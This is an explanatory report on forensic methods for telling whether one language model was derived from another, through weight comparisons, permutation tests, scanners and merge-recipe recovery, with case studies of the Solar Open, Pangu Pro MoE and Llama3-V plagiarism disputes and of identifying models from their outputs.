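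GhostSpec achieved an F1 score of 0.987 on 55 pairs. F1 combines the share of declared matches that are correct with the share of true matches that the test finds. Wang and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on those same 55 pairs, so the score would probably be lower on new ones. GhostSpec also loses evidence that could distinguish unrelated models because it discards the directions. It rated the similarity between Llama-2-13B and Qwen1.5-14B, which come from different developers, at 0.78, and the similarity between Qwen2.5-14B and its own coding derivative at only 0.87.

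### Matching hidden units

Another approach is to match each hidden unit in one model with the corresponding unit in the other. Zhu and colleagues calculate the cosine similarity between every unit in a layer of model A and every unit in the same layer of model B. An assignment algorithm then pairs the units one to one in the way that maximizes total similarity.

If B descends from A and nobody has shuffled it, unit 1 should pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. If the models are unrelated, the pairing should look like a random shuffle. Writing π(i) for the partner of unit i in a layer of h units, the Spearman correlation measures how well the order survives:

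r = 1 − 6 Σ (π(i) − i)² ÷ [h(h² − 1)].

It is 1 if every unit pairs with its counterpart, and usually within about 0.02 of zero for a random pairing of 10,000 units.

This test depends on the units' positions, so it would still miss a copy whose units had been shuffled. Zhu and colleagues therefore devised a second version for models whose layers have two sets of incoming weights, called the gate and the up-projection. It matches the two models' units once using the gate weights and again using the up-projection weights. A shuffle has to reorder both sets in the same way or the model stops working, so in a derivative the two pairings should agree whatever order the units are in.

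The second version also works layer by layer. Meta had said that it made Llama 3.2-3B by pruning Llama 3.1-8B, and Zhu and colleagues could identify which layers of the larger model each layer of the smaller one came from. Within those layers, Meta had cut the hidden units from 14,336 to 8,192, and the remaining units came from all parts of the original layer. An investigator could use layer-by-layer matching to trace a fault to an inherited component, even if the rest of the model was new.

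### The permutation test

A similarity score needs a baseline, usually a collection of supposedly unrelated models, but some of these may be undeclared relatives. Zhu and colleagues instead make the comparison models from the suspect model's alleged parent.

Suppose Northfield wants to test whether an unlabelled model descends from Heron. The steps are:

1. Calculate a similarity score between Heron's weights and the suspect's.
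2. Make a copy of Heron and shuffle its hidden units at random, moving each unit's incoming and outgoing weights together.
3. Calculate the similarity score between the shuffled copy and the suspect.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are T shuffled copies.
5. Count how many copies score at least as high as the real Heron, breaking ties at random, and calculate

p = (1 + number of such copies) ÷ (T + 1).

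The result is a p-value, which is the chance of getting a score that ranks this high if the two models had independent random starts. It is not the chance that the models are independent.

Heron's random starting weights could just as easily have come out in any of the shuffled orders, and training would then have produced the shuffled model. So if the suspect is unrelated to Heron, the real Heron is equally likely to rank anywhere among the shuffled copies. If the suspect descends from Heron, its unit 5 still resembles Heron's unit 5, and shuffling destroys that resemblance.

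With 99 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1 in 100. An examiner who declares a match only at that value knows, without measuring any unrelated pairs, that the false match rate is exactly 1%. That rate is too high for searching a collection as large as Hugging Face's. Making more copies lowers the minimum p-value but takes more computing.

The unit-matching score avoids this problem because its distribution for unrelated models is already known. Zhu and colleagues convert the Spearman correlation in each layer directly into a p-value, and combine the L layers using Fisher's method, which compares

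−2 Σ ln(pₗ)

with a chi-squared distribution with 2L degrees of freedom. Small p-values in many layers then add up to an extremely small one for the whole model.

The guarantee holds only if Northfield treated all of Heron's hidden units alike, both in setting the random starting weights and in training. Standard training methods do this, but one that gave units different learning rates according to their position would not. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, needs a more general version of the proof. The guarantee holds regardless of how the suspect model was trained. The suspect's makers could still hide a relationship by shuffling its units, but that would cause a false non-match rather than a false match. The version of the test that compares two pairings can detect a shuffled derivative, but it has no mathematical guarantee. Zhu and colleagues showed only that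 its result behaved like a true p-value on the unrelated pairs of models they tried.

The tests covered 21 public models that share the design of the original 7-billion-parameter Llama. Six were base models and the rest were derivatives. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and all 69 gave the lowest p-value each test could report. This was 0.01 for the 99-copy version and below 10⁻³⁰⁷, the limit of the computer's arithmetic, for unit matching. The related pairs included Llama 2 and Llemma, even though 750 billion tokens of further training separate them. Comparing Llama 2 with unrelated models gave unremarkable p-values, such as 0.36 and 0.60.

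A p-value of 10⁻³⁰⁷ rules out coincidence between independent random starts, but it doesn't show how the models are related. The suspect could be Heron's child, parent or sibling, and Zhu and colleagues say that their test does not distinguish these cases. If two companies had both legally fine-tuned Heron and one accused the other of copying, the test would give the same tiny p-value.

### Heavily changed models

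Derivatives are harder to recognise after very long retraining or a change of structure. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AWM*, collected 60 related pairs, many of which had been changed in these ways. Some derivatives had been trained on trillions of further tokens. Others were made by pruning the parent or "upcycling" it, which means copying parts of a model to build a larger one with several specialised sections. Another 90 pairs, drawn from 20 base models, were unrelated.

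The AWM method first uses an assignment algorithm to compare the two models' embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token inside a model) for the tokens they share. This shows whether someone has reordered the positions in those lists or flipped their signs. AWM then undoes any such changes in the query and key matrices and compares the two models' matrices using centred kernel alignment (CKA).

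CKA compares relationships within each matrix, so it does not matter if someone has rotated one of them. For a matrix X with n rows, K = XXᵀ is a table showing how strongly each row resembles every other row, and L is the same table for the other model. The score is

CKA = HSIC(K, L) ÷ √[HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L)], where HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) ÷ (n − 1)².

H subtracts the averages and tr adds up the diagonal of the result. In effect, CKA is a correlation between the two tables.

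The basic formula can be badly wrong when there are few rows and each is long. Tang and colleagues applied it to two sets of random numbers, each with 200 rows of 8,192 numbers, and got a similarity of 0.976. The score was high because the formula includes each row's perfect match with itself, and these diagonal entries outweigh all the others. A corrected version that leaves out the diagonal gave 0.001. AWM uses a corrected version.

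Zeng and colleagues compared AWM with four other methods on their 150 pairs. One of these, HuRef, is the group's earlier method and compares products of weight matrices. Another, REEF, applies CKA to activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes text.

| Method | AUC | Related pairs found at a 1% false match rate | Same, for models with long further training |
|---|---|---|---|
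| Cosine similarity of weights | 0.860 | 43% | 60% |
| Standard-deviation curves | 0.957 | 75% | 30% |
| HuRef | 0.957 | 87% | 50% |
| REEF | 0.778 | 30% | 20% |
| AWM | 1.000 | 100% | 100% |

No unrelated pair scored above 1.5% on AWM's scale of 0 to 100%. A coding model given 5.5 trillion tokens of further training still scored 135 standard deviations above the average unrelated pair. The hardest case, a 1-billion-parameter model pruned from one with 8 billion, scored 12 standard deviations above that average.

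The 43% for plain cosine similarity is far below the 91.7% that Tang and colleagues found. This is partly because the related models in Tang's test were mostly milder modifications. But Zeng and colleagues also identified only half of the ordinary fine-tunes using cosine similarity, so the two groups probably made the comparison differently too. An error rate for cosine similarity is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which derivatives were tested and how the examiner handled details such as added vocabulary.

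Activations are a poor substitute for weights in a test of descent. Tang and colleagues found that REEF, using the threshold of 0.5 from earlier work, wrongly matched all 672 unrelated pairs in their test. Even after they corrected the CKA formula, seven base models with no common ancestor had similarities of 0.61 to 0.80, apparently because models trained on similar text learn similar internal patterns. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, found the same effect with another measure of internal activity. Models trained separately on identical data scored 0.48, higher than the 0.39 for fine-tunes of a single base. Such a measure could help show that two developers used the same data, but it could also make a company that trained its own model look as if it had stolen one.

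Tang and colleagues got better results from activations by measuring how much each layer changes them. Their method matched all 98 related pairs and none of the 672 unrelated ones, though it requires running both models.

### A scanner for public models

Most of these methods exist as research code, so anyone checking a suspicious model has to repeat the analysis by hand. Bin Adil and Aamir built modelDNA to make the check routine. A user enters the name of a model on Hugging Face, and the program compares it with 37 base models in about two minutes on an ordinary computer.

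modelDNA is fast because it reads only a sample of the weights, about 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model. It takes 32 blocks of 16,384 weights from each matrix, or about half a million weights. A fixed formula sets the positions of the blocks from the matrix's role, layer and size, so modelDNA reads the same positions in any two models of the same shape. The cosine similarity between the samples from two matching matrices is a very good estimate of the similarity between the whole matrices.

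The program combines cosine similarity, standard-deviation curves and singular values with a comparison of some smaller sets of weights, such as the scaling factors in each layer. A statistical model turns these into a probability of descent. If one signal is unavailable, the program substitutes the average for unrelated models, so missing evidence does not make a match look stronger. modelDNA reports a match if the probability is 0.90 or above. It abstains between 0.50 and 0.90 and calls the evidence suggestive but not conclusive. Bin Adil and Aamir chose this cautious design because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed derivative.

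They tested it on models whose makers had documented the parent. For all 13 models in the scored test, it ranked the true parent first, with a probability of at least 0.94. None of the 107 "hard negatives", pairs of models from different families, reached 0.90, and the highest scored 0.66. The paper says that no result fell in the abstention band, but the 0.66 score did, so a user would have seen at least one wrong parent described as suggestive.

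Zero errors in 107 comparisons is compatible with a false match rate of nearly 3%. If the rate were p, the chance of seeing no errors would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁷, which equals 5% when p is 0.028. At that rate, a search through 36 wrong base models would produce at least one false match more than 60% of the time. The real uncertainty is greater, because the 107 pairs reuse the same small group of models and are not independent. By the same calculation, finding 13 parents out of 13 is compatible with a true success rate as low as 79%.

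The benchmark's 107 negatives also leave out the closest wrong answers. Zephyr is a fine-tune of Mistral-7B version 0.1, but the benchmark does not count a match with version 0.3 as an error. Bin Adil and Aamir reason that the two versions share a lineage, so penalising the match would penalise a correct detection. That is sensible for testing whether Zephyr belongs to the Mistral family. But if the question is which version Zephyr's makers used, the other versions are the most important alternatives, and the negatives provide no false match rate for them.

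The scored test excluded two other models because modelDNA could not fully read or align them. One was SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers had expanded a 32-layer parent to 48 layers. modelDNA reported no match and noted the difference in layers. A user who did not read that note could easily mistake the result for evidence that SOLAR was an original model. The other was a quantized copy in a compressed format. modelDNA abstained on it but still ranked the true parent first.

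### Recovering the recipe of a merge

An investigator may need to know how much each parent contributed to a merged model. The most common merging methods take a weighted average of the parents' weights, or something close to it, so modelDNA can work backwards. If y is the sample of weights from the merged model and x₁, x₂ and so on are the samples from the candidate parents, then

y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …, with α₁ + α₂ + … = 1.

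The α values are the recipe. Estimating them directly is unreliable because the parents are usually fine-tunes of one base and therefore almost identical. Requiring the shares to add up to 1 allows the program to subtract the base, x₀, from everything:

y − x₀ ≈ α₁(x₁ − x₀) + α₂(x₂ − x₀) + …

This leaves the change each fine-tuning made. Changes from separate training runs tend to point in nearly perpendicular directions, so their contributions are easy to tell apart.

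Suppose three of Heron's weights are 10, 10 and 10. In Heron-Ledger they are 10.2, 10 and 10, and in Heron-Legal they are 10, 10.3 and 10. A merged model has 10.14, 10.09 and 10. Subtracting Heron's weights leaves changes of 0.14, 0.09 and 0. The first is 70% of Heron-Ledger's change and the second is 30% of Heron-Legal's, so the two models were merged in proportions of 70% to 30%. With real models the fit isn't exact, so the program finds the proportions that leave the smallest error.

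Bin Adil and Aamir checked the method against merges with published recipes. NeuralPipe-7B mixes two Mistral fine-tunes in proportions that vary by layer. The recovered proportions correlated with the published ones at 0.999 for the attention layers and 0.970 for the other main layers. For Monarch-7B, a mixture of three models in shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the estimates were 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291.

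modelDNA nevertheless did not classify Monarch-7B as a merge. Adding a second parent always improves the fit a little, even for a model that has only one, so the program requires the mixture to remove at least 30% of the error left by the best single parent. An ordinary sibling can reach about 25% by chance. Monarch reached only 22%, partly because its merging method had randomly dropped some of the parents' changes. An examiner can therefore have an accurate recipe for a merge but be unable to prove from it that the merge took place.

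The answer also depends on the list of candidates. AlphaMonarch-7B derives from Monarch-7B. When the list contained Monarch-7B and two decoys, the program assigned Monarch-7B a share of 1.000. When the list contained only more distant ancestors, the program gave one of them a share of 0.44, which looked like part of a recipe but reflected shared ancestry. The program cannot detect that the true parent is missing, so a court should ask how the examiner chose the candidates.

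### How close relatives become indistinguishable

Similarity scores that show descent very clearly tend to differ little among siblings. Suppose Heron's weights are an arrow 100 units long, and two fine-tunings each move its tip by 2 units, in directions perpendicular to the arrow and to each other. The cosine similarity between the two siblings is 10,000 ÷ 10,004, or 0.9996. A test with a threshold of 0.5 would report a match, just as it would for two copies of the same file.

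This causes errors in modelDNA. A fine-tune of one Mistral base can match both version 0.1 and version 0.3, and the program reports a tie when the probabilities are within 0.03. It also correctly identified Llama 2 as the parent of Nous-Hermes but labeled Nous-Hermes a quantized copy rather than a fine-tune. The cosine similarity of 0.9998 was above the program's 0.999 threshold for copies, and the two files stored their numbers in different formats, as they would if one were a quantized copy. When quantization reduces weights to about 4 bits, the rounding errors can be as large as the changes from light fine-tuning, so the program may label a quantized copy a fine-tune. For Calder's customers, these errors could mean blaming a fine-tuner for what quantization did to a model, or the reverse.

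Chen and colleagues developed a more sensitive measure for models with the same base. For each matrix they take the 256 most important directions from U, the part of the decomposition that GhostSpec ignores, and calculate

C = U_Aᵀ U_B.

The singular values of C are the cosines of the angles between the two sets of directions. The method averages the three smallest, which show where the models differ most, and then focuses on the layers with the lowest scores.

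| Pair | AWM | Standard-deviation curves | Directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B and a fine-tune on 10% of a dataset | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.976 |
| Llama 3.1-8B and a fine-tune on all of it | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.889 |
| Llama 3.1-8B and Meta's own chat version | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.814 |
| Qwen3-4B and its "Instruct" version | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.208 |
| Qwen3-4B and its "Thinking" version | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.184 |

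AWM and the standard-deviation curves barely register these differences, while the new measure falls steadily as the amount of fine-tuning data increases. But each score in the table shows how far a model has moved from its base, and two models from the same base can move equally far in different directions. The Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-4B score 0.208 and 0.184, although their makers trained them for different purposes. An examiner could not tell from a score of about 0.2 which of the two a suspect model was.

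An examiner who has the base and a reference copy of each sibling can do better by subtracting the base before comparing models, as in the analysis of merges. If S is the suspect, H is Heron and L is Heron-Ledger, the examiner computes cos(S − H, L − H). In the example of the two arrows, this is 0 for the sibling and 1 for a copy of Heron-Ledger, although the raw similarity between the sibling and Heron-Ledger was 0.9996. The AlphaMonarch result suggests that this can work in practice, since the program put almost all the weight on the true parent rather than the decoys.

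The method will not always work so well. Two of the models merged to make Monarch had changed from their base in nearly the same way (a correlation of 0.987), perhaps because they shared ancestors or training data. Successive versions of Heron-Ledger could easily be that similar, since Calder would probably make each one by training the previous one further. The method also requires Calder to have kept a copy of every version it released.

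These scores also don't show which model came first, because the similarity of A to B is the same as that of B to A. Determining whether Heron-Ledger came from Heron or the reverse would usually require release dates or training records.

### Why distillation leaves no trace

The permutation test cannot detect distillation, in which a student model learns only from its teacher's answers. Shuffling Heron's hidden units does not change its answers, so a student trained on those answers would be the same whatever order the units were in. The student's weights therefore contain no information about that order. The student is no more likely to resemble the real Heron than a shuffled copy, so the test treats it as unrelated, whichever similarity score the examiner uses. This argument does not cover signals that ignore the order of the units, such as singular values, but Bin Adil and Aamir believe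 that no method based on weights can detect distillation.

Weight tests do link some models described as distilled to their teachers. Zhu and colleagues got a p-value of about 10⁻⁶³ for GPT-2 and distilgpt2, a smaller model distilled from it. This is probably because distilgpt2's makers started it with some of GPT-2's layers, so it descends from GPT-2 by weights as well. If Calder started with a third company's model and trained it on Heron's answers, a weight test would correctly identify the third company's model as the parent but would not reveal Heron's involvement. A negative result against Heron would show that Calder had probably not copied its weights, but it would be no defence to a claim that Calder had copied its behaviour.

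## What happened when weight comparisons were used to accuse?

Three public accusations based on comparisons of model weights had different outcomes. In 2024 two Stanford students apologised after other developers showed that the students' model closely matched a Chinese one. In 2025 Huawei denied a similar accusation, and the dispute remains unsettled. In January 2026 the head of a South Korean company accused a rival of copying and apologised two days later.

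### Solar Open 100B

The South Korean government was backing five teams to build AI models from scratch and planned to drop one team in January 2026. On 30 December, the team led by the start-up Upstage presented its 100-billion-parameter model, Solar Open 100B. On 1 January, Ko Suk-hyun, the head of another AI company, Sionic AI, said publicly that Upstage had derived it from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Ko's evidence was a 96.8% similarity between some of the two models' LayerNorm parameters. If Ko was right, Upstage had broken the project's rules.

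Layer normalisation (LayerNorm) keeps the numbers inside a model within a steady range. At each LayerNorm step, the model rescales a list of numbers and then multiplies each one by its own learned factor. These factors are the LayerNorm parameters, and Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air both have 4,096 of them per step. Developers typically start them all at 1, and they mostly stay positive during training.

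Comparing factors that are all positive makes unrelated models look alike. Most of a model's weights lie on both sides of zero, so when an examiner multiplies the weights of two unrelated models together, the positive and negative products cancel and the cosine similarity is close to 0. When every factor is positive, there are no negative products to cancel the positive ones. Suppose four factors in one model are 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1, and in another they are 0.9, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.1. The highs and lows are uncorrelated, but the cosine similarity is 4.00 ÷ 4.04, or 0.99.

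The remedy is to subtract each list's average first. This gives the centred correlation, usually called the Pearson correlation:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) ÷ √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²].

In the example, the products in the numerator are 0.01, −0.01, −0.01 and 0.01, which sum to 0, so r is 0. If two lists are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of c times its average, their cosine similarity is 1 ÷ (1 + c²). Two unrelated models will therefore score 96.8% if the standard deviation of their factors is about 18% of the average.

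Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, made the same objection on 2 January at a public meeting that the company streamed live. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations* reports that Kim likened Ko's finding to opening two English dictionaries and remarking on how similar they were. Kim also pointed out that the parameters Ko compared made up only about 0.0004% of the model. According to Digital Today, Kim took this to mean that the other 99.9996% was completely different from other models. That doesn't follow, because Ko's comparison provided no information about the rest of the model.

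Sionic AI later invalidated its own earlier evidence in a reanalysis, *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*. The reanalysis adds two controls: INTELLECT-3, a known fine-tune of GLM-4.5-Air, and Phi-3.5-MoE, an unrelated Microsoft model.

| Pair | Cosine similarity of LayerNorm parameters | Centred correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3 (known derivative) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
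| Phi-3.5-MoE and GLM-4.5-Air (unrelated) | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and Solar Open (unrelated) | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Ko's original measure supported a stronger case that Microsoft had copied GLM than that Upstage had. The measure could not tell even unrelated models apart, let alone closely related ones.

The known derivative, INTELLECT-3, was as useful a control as the unrelated model. Without it, a correlation of 0.01 might only have meant that fine-tuning scrambles LayerNorm parameters. Sionic AI also had to rule out that INTELLECT-3 scored 1.00 because its makers had left those parameters untouched. In fact, about 96% of the values had changed in the earliest layers, though only about 0.1% had in the deepest.

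As a further check, Sionic AI compared every layer of Solar Open with every layer of GLM-4.5-Air. If Upstage had copied the model, layer 10 of one should have resembled layer 10 of the other much more than it resembled layer 30. The average cosine similarity was 0.950 for layers in the same position and 0.940 for layers in different positions.

The reanalysis also has errors. It reports a similarity of 0.99 at one layer and a standard deviation of only 0.0012 around the average of 0.950, which can't both be right for a set of 47 layers. This hardly affects the comparison, because the known derivative scores 1.00 and Solar Open scores 0.01. A low score alone doesn't prove that a company didn't copy a model, since shuffling the positions in a copied model would also bring the correlation close to zero. Sionic AI accepts that LayerNorm parameters alone cannot decide the question.

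Upstage's training records were better evidence of independence. At the meeting, Kim disclosed training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. With a full set of checkpoints, an examiner can test whether the earliest one is unrelated to GLM-4.5-Air and whether each later one descends from the one before. A company that had copied its model would need to fake a convincing series of working checkpoints leading from random weights to the copied ones.

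Kim also argued that the two models had different tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. The tokenizers share about 80,000 tokens, which is 41% of Solar Open's vocabulary of 196,000 and 53% of GLM's vocabulary of about 150,000. Both figures are below the 70% that Kim gave as typical for tokenizers of the same family. This is weaker evidence than the checkpoints because someone who copies a model can replace its tokenizer.

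By then Ko had deleted the original report and was arguing that Upstage had reused GLM's training code. Kim replied that major developers of open models don't publish their training code, so there was nothing to reuse. On 3 January Ko apologised, explaining that the project's national importance had seemed to justify going public before further checks. The science ministry still planned an extra round of verification for Upstage's submission, according to KoreaTechDesk.

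### Pangu Pro MoE

The case against Huawei was better prepared. On 30 June 2025 the company released Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter "mixture of experts", which sends each token through only some of its specialised sections. Days later a group calling itself HonestAGI posted *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) on the code-sharing site GitHub. The paper argued that Huawei had "upcycled" Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B into a larger model and trained it further.

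The correlation between the two models' standard-deviation curves was 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, with an average of 0.927 across these four kinds of attention matrix.

Unlike Ko, Yoon and colleagues also measured background similarity, finding correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for most pairs among twelve models. They checked that known derivatives had matching curves, including two fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-7B and Nvidia's fine-tune of Llama 3.1-70B. The most relevant control was Qwen1.5-MoE, which Alibaba had openly upcycled from one of its own smaller models. Its curves still resembled its parent's, so upcycling does not necessarily destroy the evidence of derivation.

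The background was small, though, since twelve models make only 66 pairs. Even if all 66 had been unrelated and none had scored as high as Pangu and Qwen, the false match rate could still have been above 4%. Nine of the 14 models listed for the experiments were Alibaba's own, so there were few comparisons between different developers. Bin Adil and Aamir cite the same range of 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated pairs, but they took it from this paper rather than measuring it again.

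A high correlation can also have causes other than copied weights. Neighbouring layers tend to have similar values, which makes the curves smooth, and two smooth curves that both rise with depth will correlate strongly. Yoon and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.9 within the Qwen family, and attributed such similarities to shared training methods. Huawei could have produced a similar curve by following Alibaba's published design closely.

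Chen and colleagues later tested the same statistic on pairs of independently trained models and on pairs of different-sized models from the same series. The scores for the two groups overlapped substantially, even around 0.92. Models in either group don't normally share weights, so this weakens the case against Huawei. However, Chen and colleagues had rescaled their scores to run from 0 to 1, so their 0.92 may correspond to a lower correlation on HonestAGI's scale.

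Yoon and colleagues' argument about the case is also circular. Huawei said it had trained Pangu on 13 trillion tokens, and they cite Pangu's match with Qwen as proof that standard-deviation curves withstand that much further training. This assumes that Huawei started with Qwen's weights, which is the point in dispute. In the test by Zeng and colleagues, comparing the curves failed to identify most derivatives that had undergone very long further training.

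HonestAGI then added similar comparisons of LayerNorm parameters, of the strength of each layer's activity, and of biases, the constants that a layer adds to its results. These appear in *LLM-Fingerprint*, a copy of the group's repository that the GitHub user sweetsky123 preserved after the original disappeared. Qwen2.5 still used biases in a part of the model where most open models had dropped them. But any model that adopted Qwen's design would have biases there too. Only a close match between the learned values could suggest copying, and HonestAGI again compared just their spread within each layer.

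HonestAGI also concedes in the repository that some other models overlap in their value and output matrices, the two kinds on which Pangu and Qwen had scored highest. Leaving out these matrices reduces the average correlation to about 0.90. HonestAGI mentions messages from people claiming to be whistleblowers on Huawei's team, but says it could not confirm their identities.

Zhang (2025), writing for the news site TMTPost, reports that Huawei's published code also contained the notice "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". This is good evidence that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, which open-source licences can permit, but it doesn't show that Huawei used Alibaba's model weights. The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reports that Huawei acknowledged using open-source code and said it had labelled and licensed that code properly. Huawei denied continuing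 the training of anyone else's model and said it had trained Pangu from scratch on its own Ascend chips.

Whether Huawei started from Qwen's weights remains unresolved. Bin Adil and Aamir say the dispute ran in the international press while no neutral party could rerun the numbers. The correlations are suggestive, and the comparisons with known derivatives make them much stronger evidence than Ko's, but a shared design and similar training could still explain them. A neutral examiner with both sets of weights could compare the matrices themselves with a method such as AWM, which can recognise upcycled models. Huawei could help settle the question by giving the same examiner its earliest checkpoints.

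### Llama3-V and MiniCPM

On 29 May 2024 Aksh Garg and Siddharth Sharma, two Stanford undergraduates, and Mustafa Aljadery released Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images. They said it rivalled OpenAI's GPT-4V and cost less than $500 to train. According to Plagiarism Today's *Stanford University Students Accused of Plagiarizing AI Model*, the GitHub user pzc163 then described its similarities to MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model by the Chinese company ModelBest and Tsinghua University.

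Both models used Meta's Llama 3, so some similarity between their weights was expected. The accusers needed evidence that Llama3-V came from MiniCPM, beyond what their shared use of Llama 3 would explain.

Some of their evidence concerned the structure of the files. According to an article on the technology site BestHub, Llama3-V ran on MiniCPM's code without modification, and MiniCPM's weights ran on Llama3-V's code once the variables were renamed. This showed that the two models had the same design, but by itself it did not rule out that the students had borrowed the code and trained their own weights.

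Informal tests of the weights, reported second-hand, suggest that Llama3-V was a lightly disguised copy of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. BestHub's *Plagiarism Allegations Between Stanford's Llama3‑V and China's MiniCPM‑Llama3‑V 2.5 Model* reports that the differences between the two sets of weights looked like random noise, with an average close to zero and a standard deviation of 0.0014. If the original weights had a standard deviation of 0.02, a plausible value for a large model, that noise would lower the cosine similarity only to about 0.998. Ordinary fine-tuning, by contrast, tends to change some parts of a model more than others, as it did with INTELLECT-3. Adding a little random noise to MiniCPM's weights also produced a model that behaved almost exactly like Llama3-V.

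The most distinctive evidence came from Tsinghua University's collection of ancient bamboo strips, which carry writing from China's Warring States period. The MiniCPM team had scanned and labelled the strips to train its model. Liu Zhiyuan, a Tsinghua professor on the team, told the news agency Xinhua that the data had never been public, according to Shine's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model*. Llama3-V could still read the strips, and it made the same mistakes as MiniCPM.

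Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of copying than shared correct answers, because two good models will agree on a character's one correct reading but could misread it in many different ways. The strips in effect served as a fingerprint, though nobody had planted them for that purpose. Another model built independently on Llama 3 would not have been able to read them, because Meta had not trained Llama 3 on the unpublished scans. The students could in theory have taught their model to imitate MiniCPM's answers through distillation. That would explain the shared mistakes, but not why the two models' weights differed only by noise.

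The developers took the model down. On 3 June Garg and Sharma apologised to MiniCPM's makers and admitted failing to credit them, according to Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024). They admitted less than they had been accused of. ScheerPost's *Stanford University team issues apology over allegations of copying Chinese project* (2024) reports that they acknowledged the two designs were very similar and said that Aljadery, whom they could no longer reach, had written the code. They did not explain how MiniCPM's weights had ended up in their model. But they offered no evidence that they had trained it independently, and the technical evidence made any explanation other than copying unlikely.

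### What separated the sound accusation from the withdrawn one

Ko could have discovered the problem by running the same calculation on one unrelated model. A single high score from an unrelated pair is enough to discredit a measure, but it takes many low ones to validate it. Showing that a false match rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent comparisons without an error. The background also has to come from the same statistic applied to the same part of the model, because similar scores can have very different meanings:

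| Statistic | Unrelated models | Known derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of the main weights (Tang and colleagues) | 0.034 on average | 0.906 on average |
| Cosine similarity of LayerNorm parameters (Sionic AI) | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Correlation of standard-deviation curves (Yoon and colleagues) | mostly 0.3 to 0.7 | nearly identical curves |

A score of 0.93 would be strong evidence of descent if it were the cosine similarity of the main weights, but no evidence if it came from LayerNorm parameters. Bin Adil and Aamir say that people argued for days over Pangu's "bare 0.927" until someone compared it with the scores of unrelated pairs. Their scanner therefore prints the background from unrelated pairs next to every score.

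The accusers of Llama3-V also had several kinds of evidence, each ruling out a different innocent explanation. HonestAGI listed more similarities, but most came from variations on one method. If following Qwen's design and training methods can produce similar curves in the attention matrices, it may do the same in the biases and the LayerNorm parameters. Counting these results as independent evidence would therefore overstate the case.

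Normally only the accused has the training records, so an accuser can't be expected to produce them. Refusing to release them proves little, because a company may have commercial reasons to keep them private. But an honest developer can use them to answer an accusation quickly. Upstage did so within a day, while Huawei responded with a written statement that outsiders could not check.

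## Can outputs show which model a system is built on?

Outputs can often identify the model behind a service if that model is on a short list of known candidates. They are weaker evidence that one model descends from another. Fine-tuning can change a model's answers a great deal while barely changing its weights, and models with no weights in common may answer alike because they learned from similar text.

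The accusers in the Solar, Pangu and Llama3-V disputes could all download the suspect model. Ashdown can't download Heron-Ledger, so it has to rely on the answers that Calder's service returns. Asking the model what it is rarely works. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) tested this on 42 models, and only one, an early Mistral model, correctly gave its exact version. Several named a rival's product. Calder could also write a false name into the system prompt.

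### Recognising a known model

Pasquini and colleagues built LLMmap to identify models from their answers to less direct questions. The idea comes from network security, where a program can recognise a computer's operating system by how it replies to malformed messages. A good question for this purpose gets different answers from different models, but similar answers from any one model whatever its system prompt. The researchers tried about 50. They included "Who created you?", harmful requests (which each model refuses in its own characteristic words), ethical questions such as "Is racism wrong?" and sentences that mix languages. A search for the best combination left eight. The tool then works as follows:

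1. It sends the eight questions to the service.
2. A language program converts each question and each answer into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents the meaning of the text.
3. A small neural network combines the eight pairs of lists.
4. One version of the network picks the likeliest of the 42 known models. Another produces a signature of 384 numbers, which the tool compares with stored signatures using cosine similarity.

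To train the network, Pasquini and colleagues simulated 75 applications for each model, varying the system prompt, the randomness of the answers and any documents supplied with the question. They tested it on applications with settings that were not used in training. The version that picks from a list identified the model correctly 95.3% of the time, or about 90% with only three questions. The signature version scored 91%, or 81% for a model left out of the network's training. The 81% figure is more realistic for a tool whose users keep adding new models.

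LLMmap's lowest score in the main test, about 85%, was for Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which it mostly confused with Smaug, another company's fine-tune of the same model. The signature version of LLMmap is trained to give these two models different signatures. This helps to identify an exact version but makes it harder to trace descent. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reports a rerun of LLMmap on 22 suspect models with known parents. LLMmap ranked the true parent first for only 5 and in the top three for 11.

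System prompts and topic filters can make models in real services even harder to identify. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) tested 12 models behind 18 system prompts, many of them long instructions like those used by commercial services. LLMmap picked the right model from 27 candidates only 36.6% of the time. A filter for off-topic questions would also have blocked 133 of its 144 attempts. An accounting assistant like Calder's, for example, might well refuse to discuss racism.

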